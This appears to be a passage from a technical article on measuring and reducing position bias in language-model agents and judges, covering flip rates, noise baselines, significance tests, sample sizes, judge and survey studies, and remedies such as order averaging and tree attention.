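
| Measure | What it shows | 50 first, 10 second | 30 first, 30 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Which slot gains choices overall | 20 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | How often a new order changes the choice | 30% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | Success in an arbitrary order | 75% | 75% |
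| Worst-case accuracy | Success that survives every order tested | 60% | 60% |
| Retention | Worst-case success as a share of average success | 80% | 80% |
| Recall standard deviation | How uneven accuracy is across positions | 10 points | 0 |
| Position coefficient | Size of the average slot bonus, in log-odds | 0.80 | 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at the lean, the recall standard deviation or the position coefficient would conclude that order had no effect in the second set, because these measures average over scenarios and opposite changes cancel. This seems to have happened for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hanna and Feng's test.

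Liu and colleagues found more evidence that position preferences differ between questions. They estimated one decision model's average preference for each position and divided it out of every answer. Across seven test sets, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 10.4 points to 12.5 after this correction. If all questions had shared a single preference, the correction would have made the gap much smaller.

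With three or more options, the flip rate can also rise while accuracy stays the same, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip.

Another weakness of the recall standard deviation is that chance differences between positions always push it up, because it cannot be negative. On a test with a single order and 285 questions per position, a model with 80% accuracy and no position bias would still typically score about 2 points. Hanna and Feng reduced this problem by pooling all the rotations, so every question counted once at every position.

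In the additive model, the lean depends on how close the options are, but the coefficient need not. An evaluator should therefore start from the coefficient to predict behaviour on a new set of options, and use the lean to measure how much being listed first shifts choices in the present set.

### More orders, lower worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as an evaluator tries more orders, because each one is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent is right on 60% of questions in every order, wrong on 20% in every order, and right on the remaining 20% in nine orders out of ten. The chance of being right on one of those last questions in all K random orders is 0.9ᴷ. Measured worst-case accuracy would be about 73% with four orders, 67% with ten and 62% with 24, and retention would fall with it, even though the agent is the same.

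When Liu and colleagues tried all 24 orders instead of four, Kev's scores dropped by 2.3 to 5.3 points across two versions of the model and two tests.

Flip rates come in two versions, and only one of them has this problem. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that lead to different choices:

pairwise flip rate = average over scenarios of (pairs of orders with different choices / all pairs of orders tested)

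The any-flip rate, which Paruchuri and colleagues used, counts a scenario as changed if any two of its runs differ. For the agent above, the pairwise rate would average 3.6% for any number of orders, provided that the agent always gave the same wrong answer to a given question. Its any-flip rate would rise from about 7% with four orders to 18% with 24. With only two orders, as in the restaurant example, the two rates are equal.

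A report of worst-case accuracy, retention or an any-flip rate therefore needs the number of orders beside it.

### Subtracting the noise

An agent may change its choice when nothing about the prompt has changed. To estimate how often, the evaluator reruns the identical order and calculates the flip rate in the same way. If 16 of the 200 restaurant scenarios give different choices when the evaluator repeats one order, the same-order flip rate is 8%, and

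flipping attributable to order = 30% − 8% = 22 points

Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on the two Gemini models in their June 2026 audit. On MMLU-Pro, they attributed about 51% to 75% of the changed answers to order. They treat the result as an estimate of excess instability, because the subtraction cannot identify which individual changes order caused.

A little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Let p be the probability that the agent picks Rosa's when Rosa's is first, and q the probability when it is second. Two runs in the first arrangement disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs in the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run from each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-order rates from the cross-order rate leaves

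(p − q)²

The excess is the square of the change in probability, averaged over scenarios. If swapping the restaurants changes the agent's probability of choosing one of them from 73% to 27%, the cross-order flip rate is 61%, the same-order rate is 39% and the excess is 21 points, although the probability changed by 46 points. The excess can therefore be small even when the order effect is sizeable, if the agent chooses erratically.

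The formula also shows why the evaluator should repeat both orders. Suppose p is 60% and q is 70%. The cross-order flip rate is then 46%. An evaluator who repeated only the first order would measure a same-order rate of 48% and estimate the effect as −2 points. Averaging the same-order rates of both orders gives 45%, and so the correct excess of 1 point. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated only the original order, and they warn that their estimate can be negative.

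The agent's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, also affects the result. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.7 and above, Gemini Pro 3.1's estimated excess on reordered options fell from 5.2 points to 1.7. A separate measure, the noise-corrected change in accuracy between orders, fell by a much smaller proportion, from 13.4 points to 10.2. The evaluator should therefore measure the noise baseline at the settings the deployed agent will use, and should not treat a smaller excess at a high temperature as proof of greater stability.

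The baseline also needs as many runs as the main test. If each run has a 5% chance of departing from an agent's usual choice between two options, two runs differ 9.5% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 26% of the time. Subtracting a two-run baseline from a six-order any-flip rate would therefore count ordinary noise as an order effect. Worst-case accuracy has the same problem, since an agent that is right 95% of the time in every order would get all ten runs right only 60% of the time. Comparing it with the share of scenarios that the agent gets right in all ten runs of one order corrects for this.

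The lean needs no such correction, because noise alone is as likely to cause a flip towards the second slot as towards the first. In the restaurant example, about 8 of the 16 noisy scenarios should flip each way. Subtracting these leaves roughly 42 flips towards the first slot and 2 towards the second, so nearly all the flipping attributable to order favours the first slot.

### Why 50% is not indifference

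At least three kinds of agent would pick Rosa's half the time when an evaluator balances the order, so that result alone does not show that an agent has no preference.

| Agent | Share choosing Rosa's or its equivalent | First slot's share | Flip rate, same order | Flip rate, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first option | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
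| Prefers local restaurants in half the scenarios and chains in the other half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first agent behaves as though it were tossing a coin. The three agents can't be told apart by their pooled share, only by the other columns, so there is good reason to report the results for each order as well as the average. In Buecheler and colleagues' shopping audit, Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like the second agent, taking the first option in about 97% of trials. GPT-4o took it in 56% of trials overall and in about 65% when the sales line had little effect.

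An agent that always picks the first option may be indifferent between the options and use position only to break ties. The evaluator can test this by making the first option slightly worse. Buecheler and colleagues did this by raising the price of one of several equivalent products that had no sales line. At equal prices, every model picked the first product almost every time. For the models that paid attention to price, a premium of at most 3.2% offset the first slot's advantage, so they were using position for little more than breaking ties. GPT-4o mini needed a premium of 14%. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B still favoured the first slot at a premium of 80%, which suggests that they were not just breaking ties.

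### Paired tests and clusters

The 200 scenarios are a sample, and another 200 would give somewhat different figures. To calculate an interval for the lean, the evaluator scores each scenario +1 if the agent picked the first slot twice, −1 if it picked the second slot twice, and 0 if it picked the same restaurant twice. The average score is the lean, and

standard error = √((flip rate − lean²) / number of scenarios) = √((0.30 − 0.04) / 200) = 0.036

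The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 13 to 27 points. For the flip rate, the same method gives about 24% to 36%.

This calculation treats each scenario as one unit and keeps its two runs together. Treating all 400 runs as unrelated would give an interval for the lean of about 10 to 30 points, which is needlessly wide. The mistake is more serious with repeated runs. If the evaluator ran every scenario ten times in each order and got the same choices each time, treating the 4,000 runs as unrelated would narrow the interval to about 17 to 23 points, although the repeats would have added no information about how other scenarios might turn out.

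Xiao and Yu used the same pairing to estimate how result order affected their search agents:

effect = average over questions of (outcome in one order − outcome in the other)

Each question acts as its own control, so differences in difficulty cancel.

McNemar's test checks whether a lean towards one slot could be due to chance. It ignores the 140 stable scenarios and compares the 50 flips towards the first slot with the 10 towards the second. If neither slot had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. But the test cannot show that an agent is insensitive to order, because a split of 30 and 30 would give no evidence of a lean even though the choice changed in 60 scenarios.

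Hanna and Feng used McNemar's test for a different comparison, checking whether each prompting method got different questions right than direct answering did. Because they made many comparisons, they applied Holm's correction. With m comparisons and a threshold of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/m, the next below 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

For measures without a convenient formula, such as retention or the excess over the noise baseline, evaluators can use a bootstrap. The computer draws 200 scenarios at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure from every run of the scenarios it drew. These runs should include the same-order reruns, so that the interval covers the uncertainty in both rates. The computer repeats this thousands of times (Hanna and Feng used 10,000), and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the 22 points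 in the example, the interval would be roughly 15 to 29 if noisy scenarios were no more likely than others to change with the order.

Sometimes the scenario is too small a unit. If an evaluator writes 200 scenarios by filling in ten templates, those from one template may behave alike, and the bootstrap should draw whole templates. A rough guide to the loss of information is

effective number of runs = runs / (1 + (runs per cluster − 1) × ρ)

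where ρ is the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between clusters. Buecheler and colleagues had 144 runs at each price, 24 from each of six product pairs. If ρ were just 0.1, those runs would be worth about 44 independent ones.

They resampled whole product pairs for this reason, and they warn that with only six pairs the interval can still be too narrow. For a line calling the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, their interval ran from 10.9% to 17.1% of the price. The estimates for individual pairs ranged from 10.0% to more than 26%. More runs on the same six pairs would not show how the line works on other pairs.

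### When position changes the effect of a treatment

An evaluator may want to know whether a sales line works better on the first product than on the second. The answer can depend on whether the effect is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose the products are equally good, and the first slot and the sales line each add 1 to a product's log-odds. The line raises the chance of choosing the first product from 73% to 88%, a gain of 15 points, and the chance of choosing the second from 27% to 50%, a gain of 23. In percentage points, the line appears to work better in second place, but its effect in log-odds is the same in both slots. Reporting the results for each slot lets readers see whether an interaction appears on only one scale.

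In a statistical model, the evaluator tests for an interaction by multiplying the two variables. Buecheler and colleagues fitted

log-odds of choosing the product with the line = β₀ + β₁ × premium + β₂ × first + β₃ × premium × first

where "premium" is how much more the product costs, and "first" is 1 if it comes first and 0 otherwise. β₂ is the advantage of being first at equal prices, and β₃ shows whether that advantage changes as the premium rises. For the four strongest lines, the interval for β₃ included zero, and adding the term moved the line's estimated value by about one percentage point at most.

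Position still mattered a great deal. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 25.7% of the price to GPT-4o when the product came first and 13.1% when it came second. A constant bonus for one position can produce this difference without any interaction, since a product that is already favored can be priced higher and still be chosen. The test was also weak, with six pairs and wide intervals. Measuring the difference between a treatment's effects in the two positions as precisely as their average takes about four times as many scenarios, so a study that can barely detect a treatment effect will usually miss an interaction.

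### How many scenarios and how many orders

A pilot run of a few dozen scenarios gives a rough flip rate and lean, and the standard error formula then gives the number of scenarios required:

number of scenarios = 1.96² × (flip rate − lean²) / margin²

With the restaurant agent's flip rate of 30% and lean of 20 points, estimating the lean to within 5 points takes about 400 scenarios. Halving that margin takes four times as many. In smaller tests, Paruchuri and colleagues' bootstrap intervals for flip rates were about ±8 points with 150 questions and ±12 to 15 points with 50.

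If the aim is only to detect a lean, the sample size that matters is the number of scenarios that flip. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-to-one split between the slots at the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator needs about 29 flips, or 290 scenarios if 10% of them flip. A three-to-two split takes about 194 flips, or 1,940 scenarios at the same flip rate.

With a fixed number of runs, testing each scenario in more orders means testing fewer scenarios. The table shows this trade-off for 1,200 runs, assuming that orders are random and that accuracy varies between and within scenarios as much as in the restaurant example.

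| Scenarios | Orders each | 95% margin for average accuracy | What the extra orders allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | ±2.5 points | No measure of flips |
| 600 | 2 | ±3.1 points | A pairwise flip rate |
| 120 | 10 | ±6.2 points | Worst-case accuracy over ten orders |
| 50 | 24 | ±9.4 points | Every order of four options |

To estimate an average or a pairwise flip rate, it is usually better to run more scenarios in two orders each than to run fewer scenarios in more orders. More orders are worth running when measuring worst-case accuracy, because two will miss many failures. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests on text, testing two orders revealed between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orders.

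Measuring the noise baseline also requires repeated runs of the same order. For a scenario with two options, running each order twice gives one comparison within each order and four between the two orders. The 200 restaurant scenarios would then take 800 runs.

### Refusals and missing runs

When an agent declines to choose, the evaluator should record "no choice" as a separate outcome and report how often it occurs in each order. Suppose an agent picks Rosa's when it is listed before Luna but declines to choose when the order is reversed. Dropping the refusal would hide an order effect, and counting it as a choice of Luna would record a preference the agent didn't express.

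When a run times out, returns an empty reply or gives an answer that the scoring program cannot read, the agent's choice is unknown. For these cases, Hanna and Feng reported both end-to-end accuracy, which counts every unscored output as wrong, and conditional accuracy, which excludes those outputs. The two were nearly identical for most of their methods but differed widely for some that relied on the text-matching program.

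Missing runs could change the estimated lean. Suppose the restaurant evaluator had started with 220 scenarios and lost both runs in 20 of them. If the agent would have picked the first slot in both runs of all 20, the true lean is 60/220, or 27 points. If it would have picked the second slot each time, the lean is 20/220, or 9 points. The agent leans towards the first slot either way, but the size of the lean is much less certain than the interval of 13 to 27 points suggests.

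When more trials are missing, even the direction of the effect can be in doubt. This was the case for Claude Fable 5 in Xiao and Yu's search test, where only 160 of the 200 trials that put the wrong document first gave usable results. Buecheler and colleagues removed Nova Pro from their main results because it gave no usable answer in 21% of trials. Excluding a model is reasonable when so much data is missing, provided that the report names the model and gives the share of trials without a usable answer.

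## Conclusions that change when the order changes

Grading chatbots' answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two answers to a question is better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that the order of the answers could change which one won. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, an open model, with answers from ChatGPT and from another open model, Alpaca-13B. They gave each judge every pair in both orders and instructed it not to let the order affect its judgment.

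| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answer always came second, but on only two when it came first. Vicuna's win over Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge, held in both orders. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when its scores for the two answers were at most one point apart on a ten-point scale, and were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more.

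Balancing the order made the comparison fairer but did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Three of the researchers also graded the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 60.9% of the time when it explained its reasoning first and the researchers averaged six samples. Agreement was 62.5% when three of the six samples came from each order, but with 80 questions that difference could be chance.

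### Newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have also compared, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason at length.

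A judge can be consistent and still biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, yet it had the largest position bias of any judge they tested. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1. The researchers therefore recommend testing both orders as well as repeating runs. However, their measure of position bias is an average, so a judge could still appear unbiased if its changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

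A low bias on one test may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, found an order problem in the same model's verdicts on 908 pairs. The model favoured the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary in that study, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

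The layout of the prompt may explain some of these reversals. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Longer summaries had at first won 74% of the decided comparisons, so the researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries. The table shows how often a judge chose the same slot both times.

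| Judge | Article first: 1st slot twice | Article first: 2nd slot twice | Article last: 1st slot twice | Article last: 2nd slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, judges favoured the summary next to the article. An evaluator who tried only one layout would have called DeepSeek-V3.1 biased towards either the first summary or the second, depending on the layout. Similarly, in the two studies of retrieved passages described earlier, models did best when the right passage was next to the question.

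Letting a judge declare a tie, with no other change, made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight cases. GPT-5 mini less often chose the same slot in both orders, but it often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues found that when judges rated each quality separately, having them write an analysis first and allowing ties reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But these judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and they called a tie both times in more than half.

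### When a ranking survives

A model that often changes its choice when two texts swap places can still rank a large set of texts well. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare 200 school texts for readability, then checked the rankings against teachers' judgments. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs, and in the rest it chose whichever came first. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent in 78% of pairs.

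This is possible because a judge that picks whichever text comes first in both orders gives each text one win, so the pair doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. The ranking then depends on the pairs where the judge is consistent, which tend to be those with a clear difference. Gemma was consistent in 46% of pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps in the teachers' ratings, but in only 9% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest. Across both of the study's text collections, consistency on pairs with large gaps predicted the accuracy of a judge's ranking. Overall consistency was a weaker predictor, and its correlation with accuracy could have been due to chance.

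The ranking is reliable only because the evaluator runs each comparison in both orders. If one text always came first, Gemma would choose it in most comparisons. A good ranking is also little help to someone who wants the judge to choose between two similar answers.

Zarei and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the summaries on which judges changed their verdicts were barely more alike than the others. But they measured similarity in wording and structure, not differences in quality. All of their summaries were also close paraphrases, so they varied little.

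How an evaluator treats conflicting verdicts can also change the conclusion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that a position-swap rule lowered judges' accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts. Like worst-case accuracy, the rule gives no credit for a verdict that is right in only one order, so the drop doesn't mean that the judges got worse.

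### Whose opinions a model represents

Some researchers give language models opinion polls and compare the answers with those of different social groups to see whose views the models represent. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that such comparisons can be misleading. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

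Models appeared to represent particular populations when the answers were in their usual order, but they also tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on which answer to the question about sex came first.

The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over every order of the answers, or over a large sample of orders for long questions and for OpenAI's models. The base models, which had no instruction tuning, now gave each answer nearly the same probability, even when nearly everyone in the census had given the same one. Across questions, models' answers were on average no closer to those of the US population, or of any state, than to an even split.

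A model can seem to represent one group better than another because that group's answers are more evenly split. Suppose a model's answers to a yes-or-no question, averaged over both answer orders, are 50–50, while one group splits 55–45 and another 90–10. The model will look closer to the first group, whatever the question is about. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in other surveys that earlier researchers had used.

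Even after the check, instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, and among models with more than 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census. An even average is weak evidence that a model has no opinion, since a model that always chose A would produce one too. Newer models can have preferences that remain after balancing, as Rahman and Salam's models did for the Nordic answers to their dilemmas.

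### Paired CVs

Studies of hiring bias often show a model two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and ask which candidate is better. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions for gender and position bias and found a preference for women in nearly all of them. Readers need to know whether such a study balanced the names across positions and CVs, as the shopping audit did with its sales lines, to interpret the result.

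Suppose a model chooses between two equally good CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. A woman's name adds 0.3 to a candidate's log-odds of being picked, and coming first adds 0.55. The model then picks the woman 70% of the time when she comes first and 44% when she comes second. A study that always listed her first would greatly exaggerate the preference for women, and one that always listed her second would find a preference for men. Averaging the two orders gives 57%, so the model does prefer women overall. But order still matters more than gender for any one applicant. Moving the woman from second to first raises her chance by 26 points, while the average gap between women and men is 14 points.

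### Values inferred from forced choices

Researchers also infer a model's values by making it choose between two outcomes at a time. *Utility Engineering* controlled for order by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the choices. Averaging prevents a constant bias toward one position from reversing the measured preference between two outcomes, but it can make the preference look weaker than it is.

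Suppose a model prefers one outcome to another by 1 in log-odds. If being listed first adds 1 to an outcome's log-odds, the model picks the preferred outcome 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. If being listed first adds 3, the figures are 98% and 12%, and the average of 55% corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. An evaluator comparing two such models might conclude that one has a preference four times as strong as the other's, although the two preferences are equally strong. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the correct value of 1 in both cases. To do this, the evaluator needs the model's probabilities in each order, or enough runs to estimate them.

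The order can also determine whether a preference seems to exist. In Buecheler and colleagues' shopping audit, the line "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 7.1% of the price to GPT-4o when the product with the line came first, but a neutral sentence in the same position was worth 7.2%. When the product with the line came second, the claim was worth nothing. An evaluator who tested only the first order might wrongly conclude that the claim was persuasive. A stronger claim, that the product was the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers, had an effect in both orders, worth 22.8% of the price when the product came first and 20.4% when it came second.

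### A bias borrowed from another task

An evaluator can also go wrong by using an order effect from one task to predict behaviour in another. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shopping agent that chooses among six products. A formula, rather than a language model, scores each product on its quality, price, position and other features, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to choose it. The platform learns how to rank the products, and sellers learn how much to bid for a high position and how aggressively to word their descriptions.

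Affonso measures consumers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It fell from 0.303 in a fair market, where the platform ranked products by quality, to 0.191 when the platform and sellers exploited the agent's biases, a loss of 37.1%. When position bias was the agent's only bias, the loss was 29.4%. The second loss is 79% of the first, and Affonso concludes that addressing position bias alone would eliminate nearly 80% of the harm.

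The position bias in the formula comes partly from question answering. The first product gets a bonus of 0.40 and the last 0.15, both based on how models' accuracy changed with a document's position in Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*. Those figures measure how often a model used the right document, not how much being listed first raises a product's chance of being chosen, so a 20-point drop in accuracy cannot be converted directly into a bonus in the log-odds of a purchase.

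This mistake does not invalidate the whole simulation, because the largest bonus, 0.90 for each of the top three products, comes from the ACES shopping study, though the top-row coefficients in that study ranged from 0.34 to 1.22 depending on the model. When Affonso cut all the position bonuses to a third of their original size, the simulation still produced a loss, but it fell from 37.1% to 24.8%.

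Another problem with the 79% figure is that it compares the loss from position bias alone with the loss from all the biases together. Endorsement badges alone caused a loss of 22.1%, which is 60% of the total by the same method. These two shares add up to more than 100% because the biases interact. When Affonso removed position bias and kept the others, the percentage loss fell by 63%, to 13.6%.

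Even the 63% overstates what consumers would gain. Affonso calculates each loss relative to a fair market in which the agent has the same biases. In that market, the best product comes first and gets the badge, so the biases help the agent choose it. The formula gives so little weight to quality that, without any biases, the best product would lead the worst by only 0.05 in log-odds. With the published settings, an unbiased agent would choose almost at random and give consumers a benefit of about 0.14, less than they get from the biased agent in the exploited market. Removing only position bias would leave the benefit roughly unchanged, at about 0.19. The simulation shows how a platform that sells its top positions can harm consumers whose agents favour those positions, but it doesn't show that correcting position bias would remove most of that harm.

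### Five questions for a published evaluation

The table lists five questions to ask about any agent evaluation and applies them to the benchmark that Buecheler and colleagues released with their shopping audit.

| Question | What goes wrong otherwise | The shopping benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluators report the order? | Nobody can tell which option had the advantage | Yes, with the prompts, random seeds and a log of every trial |
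| Did they vary it? | The result may hold for only one order | Yes, each product came first in half the trials |
| Did they balance it across treatments? | A slot's advantage looks like a treatment effect | Yes, the sales line appeared equally often on each product and in each position |
| Did they rerun the same order? | Random changes look like order effects | Yes, six times for each arrangement at each price |
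| Did they analyse the results by position? | Opposite effects cancel, or a position bias looks like indifference | Yes, with separate values for first and second place |

The benchmark does well on all five, though its main results are choice shares and prices. A reader would have to calculate flip rates from the logs to find out how often order changed an individual choice, using the repeated runs to estimate the noise. The results may also not hold after a model update, as the reversal in ACES showed.

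A balanced evaluation can still give results that depend on its format. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, the decision model, with the product details as ordinary text and as structured data. The line calling a product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% of the price in ordinary text and 10.8% in structured data. Someone running a shop that sends structured data to agents would need to repeat the test in that format.

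## Reducing the effect in the agent itself

Balancing the order keeps an evaluation fair, but the agent's position bias still affects its users. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared eight ways of reducing that bias in one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they had trained as a decision model on about 891,000 questions. Because the starting model and training data were the same, differences in the results come mostly from the methods.

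### Eight remedies on one model

The results in the table are averages over seven test sets, which cover answering exam questions, sorting users' requests by type, and choosing elements on web pages. "Worst-case loss" is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the median time for one request with 151 options on one graphics card.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss | Two orders differ | Time, 151 options |
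|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 12.7% | 41 ms |
| Dividing out a position prior (PriDe) | 67.9% | 12.5 | 13.0% | About the same |
| Rescaling each position's scores | 68.0% | 10.4 | 12.6% | About the same |
| Training twice through the data, in new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 | 11.6% | About the same |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 4.7% | 268 ms |
| Filtering, then averaging over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 0% | 2,768 ms |
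| Encoding each option separately | 60.5% | 0 | 0% | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 0% | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9% | 0 | 0% | 44 ms |

The eighth method, averaging over every rotation of the list, is missing because it was too slow to score on the longest lists, taking 4,785 milliseconds per request with 151 options.

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues designed for label bias, is a calibration method that corrects the model's probabilities after they are produced. It runs a small share of the questions with their options in many orders, then averages out the effect of content to estimate the model's preference for each position. It divides the probabilities for the remaining questions by these estimates. This did not help here, because the model's position preferences differed from question to question. The correction did the most harm on the three request-sorting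 sets. Each had only 200 or 300 questions, so PriDe estimated preferences for 60 to 151 positions from just 10 or 15 questions.

Four passes through the training data, with the options reordered each time, left a worst-case loss of 9.5 points, while four passes in one fixed order raised it to 14.2. Varying the order therefore reduced the model's sensitivity to it, but the repeated training seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. It also lowered average accuracy on the three test sets least like the training data, from 59.5% to 57.1%.

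Averaging over several orders works on any model that returns probabilities. If a model returns only answers, a majority vote can replace the average. But each order requires another run, and the benefit shrinks on hard questions with many options. On MMLU-Pro, averaging over eight random orders cut the worst-case loss from 17.1 points to 7.8.

Filtering the options first removes the rest of the effect. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each option separately, so order cannot affect the answers. It shortlists the most likely options until their combined probability reaches 99%, then averages its results over every rotation of the shortlist. The shortlist's starting arrangement does not depend on the original order. The number of runs depends on the model's confidence. Four-option questions took about 5 runs on average, but requests with 151 options took 98.

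### How tree attention works

Tree attention removes the two features of a transformer that reveal an option's place in the list. Suppose a booking request fills the first 100 token positions, followed by descriptions of two options, Rosa's and then Luna. Normally, the first description starts at position 101, and the second starts where the first ends. The causal mask also lets tokens in the second description attend to those in the first, but not the reverse.

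Under tree attention, both descriptions start at position 101. Luna's tokens can attend to the request and to earlier tokens in Luna's description, but not to Rosa's. Each restaurant therefore gets the same representation wherever it appears in the list. A final token attends to the request and both restaurants. Attention produces a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so the final token's representation is also the same in either order. The model scores each restaurant by comparing its representation with the final token's.

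This takes one run, but it works only if the options have no letters or numbers that depend on their order, since these would reveal the order. Rounding errors can still break a near-tie differently from one order to another, but this changed the answer in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders.

Separate encoding also processes each option without the others, but it leaves out the question too, which makes it inaccurate. When asked which of several things is not an electromagnetic wave, the model using separate encoding picked X-rays instead of sound. It had processed the option without the word "not", and X-rays fit the topic. It answered 44.4% of such negated questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for trained tree attention and 68.0% for the model with no remedy.

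Tree attention made each training step about 20% longer and increased the time for requests with long documents from 413 to 598 milliseconds. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. The evidence for its accuracy comes mainly from one family of small models that choose without writing any text.

Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to three small models that read images. Hiding the options from one another and giving them shared positions made answers much more stable but lowered average accuracy. They recovered accuracy by training each modified model to reproduce the original model's probabilities, changing only a small set of added attention parameters. With a single run, two of the three models then had higher average and worst-case accuracy than a majority vote over several orders. When the items to swap were the image and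 the question, letting each attend to the other gave higher accuracy in most tests than separating them completely.

### Sampling among suitable tools

A developer who cannot change the model can still change how the agent chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues split tool selection into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and the program then picks one at random.

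With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, this reduced position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, on a scale where 0 is an even split between positions. The preference for particular tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108. A separate test used 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when there were only two. The filter also reads the tools as a list, so if it tends to miss tools near the end, some position bias will remain.

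This rule divides calls fairly among sellers but doesn't make the agent consistent. With five suitable tools, two runs of the same request will end in different choices 80% of the time, whether or not the order changes. The rule also ignores quality, so if one of the five tools is clearly better, the agent will still call it only a fifth of the time. The rule suits interchangeable weather services better than restaurants that differ in price and food.

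### Collecting offers and checking both sides

Shuffling a list doesn't help an agent that receives offers one at a time and accepts the first. The surrounding program could instead hold the offers until they have all arrived or a deadline has passed, then show them together in a random order. The other remedies can then be applied to the resulting list. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, order had no detectable effect on wrong answers in nine of ten models that received all the evidence at once. But the evidence they received favoured the right answer by three documents to two, while the searching agents' first page of results had one on each side, so holding offers may help less than the experiment suggests. It also makes the user wait longer, some offers may expire, and a deadline still favours businesses that reply quickly.

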